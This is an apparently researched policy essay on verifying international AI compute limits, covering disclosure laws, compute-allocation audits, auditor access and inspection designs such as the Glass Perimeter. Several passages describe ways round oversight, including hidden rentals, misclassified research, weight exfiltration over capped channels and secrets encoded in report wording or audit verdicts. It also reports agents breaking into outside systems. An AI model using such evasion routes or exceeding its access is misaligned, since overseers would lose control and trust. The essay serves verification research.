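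Leading developers have been slow to publish the training data summaries required since August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from them in March 2026. It found five from other developers, mostly open-source projects. Four passed its assessment, and the one for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, got top marks throughout. The fifth, Microsoft's summary for its Phi model, failed. Because small teams have written adequate summaries, workload is not a plausible excuse for the large companies.

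Maynard later counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, apparently shortly before enforcement began. Google had filed for Gemini 3 Pro, Meta for Muse Spark, OpenAI for GPT-5.5 and Microsoft for its Phi-4 family. The other three providers were Swiss AI, Poland's SpeakLeash and Hugging Face. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template, and described their training data only in short passages in other documents.

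The law accounts for part of the gap, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models must comply at once. Maynard attributes most of the missing summaries to this transition, but it can't explain why Anthropic's Fable 5, which Maynard lists among them, has none, since that model came out after the cut-off. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies took advantage of the year in which the Commission could not punish them. The timing fits, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all appear in the count made as that year was ending, but it doesn't prove their suspicion because some of the models were new.

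Maynard also had to search for the summaries, because there is no official register. Each company publishes its own wherever it likes, and Maynard extracted one from the source code of a web application. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so either its summary came months late or Blankvoort and colleagues overlooked it. Without a dated central register, an outsider can't tell which. A treaty could solve this problem with little effort by requiring every declaration to go to one office that records when it arrived.

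The summaries would be of little use for checking a compute limit because the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", is so broad. It includes both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters. It would also include both versions of the earlier example, with 52 and 26 trillion training tokens. No outside auditor verifies which boxes a company ticks, so even this coarse information depends on the company reporting truthfully.

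### What outsiders could check in public claims

Companies also publish a great deal voluntarily, such as test scores and safety results. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and scored each claim on six criteria for reproducibility. Using only the information released with each claim, a reader could directly verify just 21 percent of them, or about 13. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incomplete or readers had no access to what the developer had tested. If a company reports that its model refused 99 percent of harmful requests but doesn't publish the requests or the grading rules, nobody else can repeat the test.

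A larger audit used a more lenient standard. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) and 24 independent evaluation reports. Mahule judged 38.1 percent of all claims well supported, but only 26.3 percent of the safety claims. The two audits measured different things on different documents, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Both measured how well claims were supported, not whether they were true, and an honest developer can publish a claim that can't be checked. Most of the claims had nothing to do with the size of a training run, but a FLOP figure published alone has the same weakness as a test score published alone, because readers need the underlying records to check it.

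Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as safety testing, sharing information and protecting model weights. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator if its documents were enough to show that it had kept the promise.

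The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

These scores measure what companies have published, not whether they kept their promises. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that had excellent security but kept quiet about it, as Belfield advises, would score zero on security. Scores can also be too high, because the method gives credit for documents that nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, which the evidence supports. More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could not tell what many of them had done, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future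 commitments specify what will count as evidence that they have been met.

### Three disclosure fallacies

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation of why disclosure rules disappoint. They identify three mistaken assumptions behind laws on training data and call the resulting problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

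The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, if a law is meant to let people find out whether a developer trained a model on their personal data, a general statement that the dataset contains personal data isn't enough. People would need a right to ask about their own records, which no current law that Shen and colleagues examined provides. SB 53 would have the same gap if it served as a compute treaty, because its release report doesn't cover compute.

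A law can require disclosure without giving regulators the means to secure accurate reports. Shen and colleagues see a warning in American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. A model's training data is harder to check from the finished product than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure without the manufacturer's help. A model may have learned from a document without reproducing it, so failing to extract the text doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

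For training data, too, Shen and colleagues find completeness especially hard to establish, because an auditor has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

Penalties can also give developers a reason not to disclose. AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the penalty can be $2,500 or less per violation. Full disclosure, however, might expose the developer to a much larger copyright claim. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally break the disclosure law to avoid the bigger liability. A party to a treaty would face a similar choice if it had exceeded a cap, since a truthful declaration would prove the breach. The penalty for a missing or false declaration therefore has to be larger than the penalty for the violation it conceals.

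The impact gap arises when published information does not change anyone's behaviour. Consumers often ignore or misunderstand mandatory disclosures, and companies may carry on as before. This is less of a problem between states, because a government that has slowed its own developers has a strong reason to read its rival's declarations closely and can respond by resuming work. The other two gaps remain serious, because even a government that reads closely needs the right information and some way to test it.

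### What these rules lack for use between states

Domestic rules mostly require companies to report to a government that already has authority over them. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 has no provision for sharing them with another country. The EU is a partial exception. American companies that sell in Europe have to notify the European Commission when a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP and supply their training figures on request, so a foreign authority can obtain compute data when access to a large market depends on it. But Europe is a customer and an ally of the United States. China couldn't rely on those filings unless the Commission were free to share them, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that a leading model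 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rules also provide no routine test of whether a training report is true. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. The AI Office can demand records and test a model's abilities, but those abilities don't show how much compute was used to train it, and technical tests of the training run itself would need different access. Both laws allow for later improvements. Article 53 lets the Commission set calculation methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable". Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether outsiders can verify which models SB 53 covers.

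The largest omission is training that never leads to a product. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but how much this exempts is disputed. The Commission's FAQ counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume their internal models are exempt. The question became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, because OpenAI's report gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model used only inside the company, as Andrš notes. Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained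 that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

SB 53 handles internal models better, but its quarterly summaries describe risks rather than training runs. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a treaty partner would worry about government projects at least as much as commercial ones.

Domestic rules still seem useful as groundwork for a treaty. A company that has to calculate cumulative compute for the EU needs staff and records to do so, and the AI Office gains practice in questioning its figures. Older filings could also help expose later lies. If a developer reported 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the EU in 2026 and told a treaty inspectorate in 2028 that the same run took half as much, the inspectorate could spot the discrepancy, provided it could see the first report.

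Companies can also learn bad habits from weak rules. For most of a year, the leading developers could ignore a short public form without being fined. Several filed as the Commission's power to punish approached, which suggests that the groundwork will be most useful where the regulator uses that power.

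## Reporting how all computing power was used

A treaty could go further than the European and Californian rules by requiring a declaration for every training run, including runs that never lead to a product. Much of a developer's research would still go unreported, including small experiments and the work of AI agents that write code and analyse results on chips that aren't training anything. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in half a year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A rival who saw only a list of large runs couldn't tell how much of that research spending the listed runs accounted for.

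A small entry on such a list might matter more than a large one. Epoch AI points out that some stages of training add more capability per FLOP than others. It thinks reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, probably has higher marginal returns in current models.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposed a broader report. Each company would regularly disclose how it had used all its computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure for doing this.

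The hours in such a report must add up to the total available, which makes it harder to hide a training run than in a list of runs. A thousand chips provide 336,000 chip-hours in two weeks, and the company must assign every one of them to some use. It can omit a run from a list without leaving a visible gap, but to hide the same run in an allocation report, it must falsely assign the run's hours to another use. This check works only if the auditor knows how many chips the company has, so Lifland wants auditors to verify the inventory as well as the allocation.

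### From the log to a percentage

Dean and Larsen's procedure starts with a database of every job on the company's chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also lists the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For an inference job, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

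An hour on a new chip can accomplish several times as much as an hour on an old one, so the company converts all its usage to a single unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, the training of stronger models, and any internal inference that supports this work. Idle compute includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

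Suppose a small company has about 1,500 H100s and 600 newer chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s. Its log for two weeks might look like this.

| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Newer | 160,000 | 400,000 | Capabilities |
| Experiments on training methods | H100 | 130,000 | 130,000 | Capabilities |
| Coding agents for researchers | H100 | 70,000 | 70,000 | Capabilities |
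| Answers to customers, later used in training | H100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Capabilities |
| Other answers to customers | H100 | 210,000 | 210,000 | Customers |
| Monitors that look for misuse | H100 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Safeguards |
| Safety research | Newer | 16,000 | 40,000 | Other research |
| Unused time | H100 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Idle |
| Unused time | Newer | 24,000 | 60,000 | Idle |
| **Total** | | **700,000** | **1,000,000** | |

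The four capabilities entries add up to 620,000 H100-equivalent hours, so the company publishes 62 percent. Customers receive 21 percent, safeguards and other research get 4 percent each, and 9 percent is idle. Without the conversion to H100-equivalents, capabilities research would appear to take only 54 percent, because the largest training job ran on the newer chips. If the company counted each newer chip as two H100s instead of 2.5, the figure would be 60 percent. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, so that outsiders can notice a ratio chosen to suit the company.

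The company would publish the share of its computing power that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, selected at random with larger projects more likely to be included.

To show what a reader would see, Dean and Larsen give example shares for a company working at full speed and for one that is pacing. Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal includes the full breakdown.

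| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company loses much less revenue than if it switched the chips off.

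These shares are examples, but they resemble what one company has reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how the company allocates its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the unpaced example, other research gets 4 of the 68 points that go to research, which is also about 6 percent. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A single week chosen by the company is much weaker evidence than a continuous series.

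### Why watch every chip

Lifland's first argument for these disclosures is that a company can break almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Under a waiting period, the auditor has to know that no internal job is running the restricted model and that the company isn't using another company's models for its research. Under an approval rule, someone has to establish that no data centre is training models without permission. Even a rule that only demands safeguards, such as monitoring for AI agents, fails if the company can switch the monitors off on some of its chips. Lifland exempts only extreme measures, such as shutting the chips down.

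This matters more when the violation needs less compute. The training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 90 days, so an auditor could lose track of a few percent of that cluster for the same period and still rule out a second run of that size. Using a finished model for research takes far fewer chips. The argument is therefore stronger for waiting periods and research caps than for a high cap on single runs.

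The second argument is about stored progress, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Suppose a treaty delays a developer's next large run by a year but leaves its researchers free to experiment, and they double the efficiency of training every six months. When the run starts, its methods are four times as efficient, so 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Much of the progress the treaty was meant to spread out then arrives at once. In the meantime, China or anyone else could steal the unused methods. Limiting research compute slows the discovery of the methods as well as their use.

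The example assumes that methods found in small experiments also work in large runs. If researchers need large runs to test their ideas, less progress will accumulate. But reallocation leaves the chips in place, so a company that had cut its capabilities share to 20 percent could return to 66 percent as soon as an agreement collapsed, more than tripling its research compute. The AI Futures Project calls compute held back in this way "dry tinder" and thinks it could make progress very fast after a breakdown. In response, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" between countries.

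### How much a percentage cap would slow research

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable regime.

A simple model gives some idea of the effect of the 20 percent cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

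labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Cutting research compute from 66 to 20 percent leaves 30 percent of the original amount. If labour stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.30^0.45, or about 58 percent of its old speed. But AI agents that help with research run on the same limited compute, so labour would fall too. If it fell in the same proportion, progress would drop to 30 percent of its old speed, and the true effect probably lies between the two.

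Tadepalli draws a similar policy conclusion from Anthropic's recent record. The evaluator METR had attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for this. If so, limiting research compute would restrain one of the main causes of the acceleration.

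A percentage cap allows more research as a company's computing power grows. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its spending, 20 percent of it would equal today's 66 percent after about ten months. The company's research would then be back at its old scale, though still less than a third of what it could have done without the cap. A treaty intended to last for years would need a falling percentage or a limit in H100-equivalent hours. A percentage cap also creates another loophole because idle chips count in the total. A company could install racks it had no use for and add a fifth of their capacity to its research allowance.

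### How the percentage could be wrong

Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capabilities research precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling or adjusting their projects, and that experts would apply similarly. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project than miss a harmful one. If the boundary proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

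Westover and Sheffield's strictness could limit safety research. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may help researchers detect deception and also train a better model. Counting it as capabilities research protects the cap, but a company that has used up its allowance would then have to stop some of the safety work that the slowdown was supposed to make time for. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for calculating a percentage, but a small experiment can still lead to a valuable method.

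The AI Futures Project's earlier plan, under which companies publish their safety research, avoids some of these judgements. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all the compute and share the results with its competitors. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best code and algorithms out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant to its real models. The group suggests starting with about 5 percent of compute, which is small enough to tolerate if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the share once the rules work.

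Readers can use the 30 published project descriptions to check for misclassification. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that none of the 30 draws would include it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the misclassified part were 2 percent, the chance would be 55 percent for one report, but the chance of missing it in every report would fall quickly over a year. Sampling therefore limits how much capabilities research a company can hide as safety research, provided that readers can recognise it from the descriptions.

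Service to customers offers more room to hide work, since it takes 51 percent of compute in the paced example and could include work that a friendly customer does for the company. If the contract forbids storing transcripts, the log contains only an account, a model and a token count. The auditor would have to investigate who the customer is and whether the customer sends anything back to the company.

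A company can also do research on someone else's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mostly rent. The supply of chips outside any one company is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Dean and Larsen's log is supposed to cover all the compute a company uses, but the company keeps the log, so it can't reveal a rental the company leaves out.

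An auditor might be able to use invoices to check a company's log of computing use, by comparing the chip-hours in the log with what the company paid its cloud suppliers. Public accounts contain too little detail for this. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complained in early November that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how much it paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or filed its computing contracts with them. The auditor would need those contracts and, ideally, the suppliers' own records. Even with these, the auditor could miss chips that a friendly company rented in its own name. Finding data centres that appear in nobody's accounts requires different methods.

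The published share can be wrong even if nobody lies. A research manager whose project doesn't fit under the cap has a reason to emphasise its safety benefits, and an employee who sorts hundreds of such projects has a reason to accept that description. Dean and Larsen think rented compute and misclassification are especially likely to distort the figures in this way. They want each report to state that the company is not using either method to get round the limit. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. Executives who could be punished for a wrong number would probably check it more carefully, although staff could still deceive them.

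### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to defeat it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure, but nobody has yet tested such a system against a company trying to cheat.

The meaning of the 6 percent depends on whether it is a percentage of the reported share or of all the company's compute. If it is a percentage of the reported share, a company that reports 20 percent might be using 21.2 percent, which hardly matters. If it is a percentage of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 26 percent, which is 30 percent more research compute than the cap allows. In Greenblatt's equation, that speeds up research by about 13 percent if labour stays the same and by 30 percent if labour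 grows in proportion. The auditor could then be confident that a company was below 20 percent only if it reported 14 percent or less.

Even with the larger error, a report would clearly show that a company had slowed down, since 26 percent is far below 66. The error matters more under strict limits, such as the AI Futures Project's earlier plan, which left 5 percent of compute for capabilities research. An error of 6 points would more than double that share, and it could also hide a serious project. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, 6 percent of the chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, roughly 25 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. An allocation report with this margin of error could support a moderate cap on research, but a treaty that banned particular training runs would still need other evidence.

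### Waiting for a warning sign

Dean and Larsen's cap would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong, while the if-then rule proposed by IFP would take effect only after a company crossed a risk threshold. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If a company crossed the threshold, they would encourage it to move compute and talent towards serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

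This version sacrifices less if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule in advance. But it is harder to verify, because the auditor has to establish both that a company crossed the threshold and what it did afterwards. Compute records can help show what the company did, but they are weak evidence of what a model can do. They would also need finer categories, because IFP wants to restrict only the riskiest automated research. Anthropic has attempted something similar by estimating that AI-driven work took about 12 percent of its research compute in the July week.

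The two sides could easily disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed capabilities improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Rival states would each have a reason to prefer the interpretation that let their own companies continue.

A conditional rule also requires record-keeping to start before the trigger is reached. If a company begins logging only after it crosses the threshold, nobody can tell how much its use of computing power has shifted. IFP recommends building verification capacity now, through a consortium of government and industry that would develop the technology and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both versions of pacing could therefore start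 with the same disclosures, and the argument over when to impose a cap could be settled later.

### When the auditor answers to a rival state

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the amount and allocation of compute verifiable today or in the near future. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Both are right that chips are easier to count than ideas, but an auditor may still be unable to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet technically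 or organisationally feasible.

A domestic regulator can manage with less certainty, because it can question employees, protect whistleblowers and prosecute executives. Dean and Larsen's preferred channels, SB 53 and financial reporting, rely on those powers. The powers deter a company from deceiving its government, but they do nothing if the government wants the company to cheat. A state could supply a company with unlisted chips, order it to keep a second set of records and promise that nobody would face charges. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an agreement between the United States and China to require deeper access for auditors and stronger hardware-based checks than a domestic rule would.

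The two governments would also have to agree on an auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry mainly about auditors who depend on the company for money, and recommend disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company. An auditor who answers to a rival state has the opposite bias, because they gain from finding violations and can allege one whenever a classification is doubtful. If a safety project also makes models slightly better, the home government will call it safety research and the rival will call it a breach. For a treaty, a crude definition that both sides apply the same way may be better than an accurate one that depends on judgement.

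Access would be the hardest part to negotiate, as one friendly auditor's experience suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, and METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that might help other developers. METR could still tell readers when an important finding depended on redacted material. A Chinese government deciding whether to slow its own companies would have to take an American organisation's word for such a finding. If it sent its own auditors instead, they would see much of what Anthropic withheld from its competitors.

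Finally, if American companies have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, capping research at 20 percent of each country's compute would let the Americans do several times as much research. China would be verifying American compliance with a rule that preserved the American advantage. The cap could instead be the same number of H100-equivalent hours for both countries, but the United States would then have to give up much more.

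## Who receives the information, and what disclosure gives away

The choice of auditor is part of the wider question of who gets to read a declaration. The reader could be the public, rival companies, the other government, or inspectors who see everything and report only whether the developer complied.

### Possible readers

The other government has to be one of the recipients, because its own restraint depends on what the declarations show. It can also compare them with what its intelligence services know. But it has more to gain than anyone else from the secrets that disclosure reveals.

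Rival companies understand training runs better than most inspectors do. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that rivals also have perhaps the best incentives to expose a violation. The AI Futures Project agrees that they would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but expects them to share a bias against industry-wide rules. Rivals could also copy any methods they saw.

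The METR employee favours a much wider readership, after working on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had to prepare its questions in advance, and each needed an obvious connection to that risk. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. When more people saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The companies took part voluntarily and could set the terms. A treaty might give its auditors stronger rights, but a small team would still overlook things that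 a large one would catch.

Inspectors who report only a verdict give away the least, but their verdict covers only the questions that the treaty's drafters thought to include.

### Publishing almost everything

AI 2040, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI under "total research transparency". According to Planned Obsolescence's summary, anyone could see roughly what an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Weights, customer data and a few other items would stay secret, even from the researchers.

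The plan would separate two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run only approved models, including chatbots and most AI agents. They would accept any request but let out only verified model outputs, so that nobody could smuggle out the weights. Research data centres could train models and run experiments. Several companies would have their buildings on one research campus, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure each company logged its work. AI agents that do AI research would also run there, on chips verified to be performing only inference.

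The campus keeps its information in three databases:

- A closed internal database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers that models produce while running, and some of the datasets and training settings. No human can look inside it.
- An open internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People can read it only from inside the campus.
- A public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, along with the researchers' activity on the chips. Anyone can read it.

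Anyone can request material from the open internal database, but all outgoing information must share a channel of about 1 megabyte per second. People bid for space on the channel at auction, and the public database receives a copy of whatever the winner takes out. Members of the public can also rent chips on the campus, follow the loss curves of current training runs, and experiment on unfinished models.

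The cap slows the theft of model weights because they take up so much space. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controlled the whole channel would need about 12 days to send it out, and one who controlled a hundredth of the channel would need more than three years. The cap does little to protect a new training method, because its code and notes might fill only 1 megabyte, which would take one second to send over the whole channel.

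This protection would be weaker if every campus had its own channel, because a thief with access to ten campuses could send a tenth of the model from each and finish in 28 hours. Finished weights also have to reach the inference data centres over a much faster connection, which the cap doesn't cover.

The AI Futures Project argues that public logs would make cheating harder to plan. A developer that wants to disguise a banned training run from government auditors only has to outwit a small, overstretched team, but it can't predict what analyses strangers will run on public logs.

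This is plausible, but the cap that protects the weights also limits how much data readers can receive. One megabyte per second is 86 gigabytes a day, shared among all readers worldwide, and a large campus would probably produce far more log data than that. Most readers would have to send an AI system to search the internal database and bring back a short report. Their findings would then depend on software running on the campus and on the monitors that keep the logs accurate. The closed database would also be an obvious place to hide a violation, since no human may examine the datasets and settings stored there.

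Shared methods would also give companies less reason to race. Many researchers think AI is easier to supervise while it reasons in readable text. A company may still study designs that reason in unreadable numbers, because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If every competitor could copy the result immediately, the company would gain almost no advantage from making its models harder to supervise. But sharing only weakens this incentive among developers that publish. A secret project could use everyone else's methods without sharing its own, so total transparency might increase the reward for running one.

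The group prefers this design mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Governments would have to decide which methods to ban, and today most experts with the latest information work for the companies being regulated. With public records, independent researchers could challenge the companies' advice. They could also find out whether a developer had trained a model to be secretly loyal to someone.

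The AI Futures Project admits several drawbacks. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they couldn't hide the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan, and secret projects would learn many of the published methods. Planned Obsolescence adds that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China, and predicts a more limited system based on outside auditors.

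### How much would leak under narrower designs

Methods are hard to keep secret even if nobody publishes them. A valuable method is often compact and easy to pass on, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and employees' heads. The study identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain these methods. Experts considered human routes, such as careless conversations, highly feasible even for weak adversaries.

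The AI Futures Project describes two designs that would keep more of the methods private. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a secure area where American and Chinese auditors can see enough to verify the agreement. Only the researchers, model weights and reports approved by both sides may leave. The two governments can decide how much to remove from the reports, but the researchers remember what they have learned.

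Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors stay on site and may not send information out. Someone could leak pieces of the weights even through a written report, by encoding them in its wording. Too little information would come out for anyone else to supervise the work, so the two governments would have to leave most judgements to their auditors inside.

The group offers very rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each design, and says that its members are not security experts. The last column below illustrates what these guesses might mean, assuming that legal research makes training eight times as efficient (three doublings) and that each percentage is the share of those doublings a secret project would obtain. It shows how many chips the project would have needed with the old methods to match what it can now do with 10,000.

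| Design | Who sees the methods | Guessed leak | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 40,000 |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who may leave | 47% | 27,000 |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who stay on site | 14% | 13,000 |

On these assumptions, opening the research to everyone makes the secret project about 1.5 times as powerful as it would be under filtered transparency. Slowing the research would have a larger effect. If legal research produced one doubling instead of three, total transparency would give the project the equivalent of only 16,000 chips. This supports the group's main answer to leaks, which is to limit how many new methods anyone discovers.

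High security is also expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against the most capable adversaries to require isolated facilities, government vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They say the central principle of such security is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know a complete method. A treaty inspector who has to understand the whole training run necessarily weakens compartmentalisation.

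The AI Futures Project's last option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors would then need chip declarations and physical visits, but no digital access to the clusters. Banning a whole activity can make cheating much easier to recognise, but it also gives up the activity's benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the underlying dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing the valuable civilian ones.

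### The Glass Perimeter

The Glass Perimeter, a design based on a draft by Naci Cankaya, would let an inspector examine secret material without taking it away. The design assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips, so it uses a glass splitter with no electronics to divide the light in the fibre-optic cables that enter and leave a data centre. Each side receives the same data stream and processes it on its own computers.

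The inspecting side has a computer inside the data centre that monitors everything sent out, including answers to customers. The computer is allowed to send back only a signed hash of each output. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The data centre's operator passes the hashes on and can also calculate them itself to check that nothing else is hidden in the message.

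The inspectors later choose outputs to audit. For each one, the operator brings the original request and the model's weights to a sealed room in the data centre. Computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation, compare the result with the stored fingerprint and check whether the output was allowed. Only a signed verdict leaves the room. If 300 randomly chosen outputs all pass, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all outputs broke the rules. If 10,000 pass, they can be equally confident that fewer than 0.03 percent did.

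Even a pass-or-fail verdict can carry some information. The inspecting side could rig its audit computer to encode a secret in its passes and fails, at one bit per audit. Ten thousand audits would carry a little over a kilobyte, which might be enough to summarise a training method. But each false fail would accuse the operator of a violation, and the operator could contest it.

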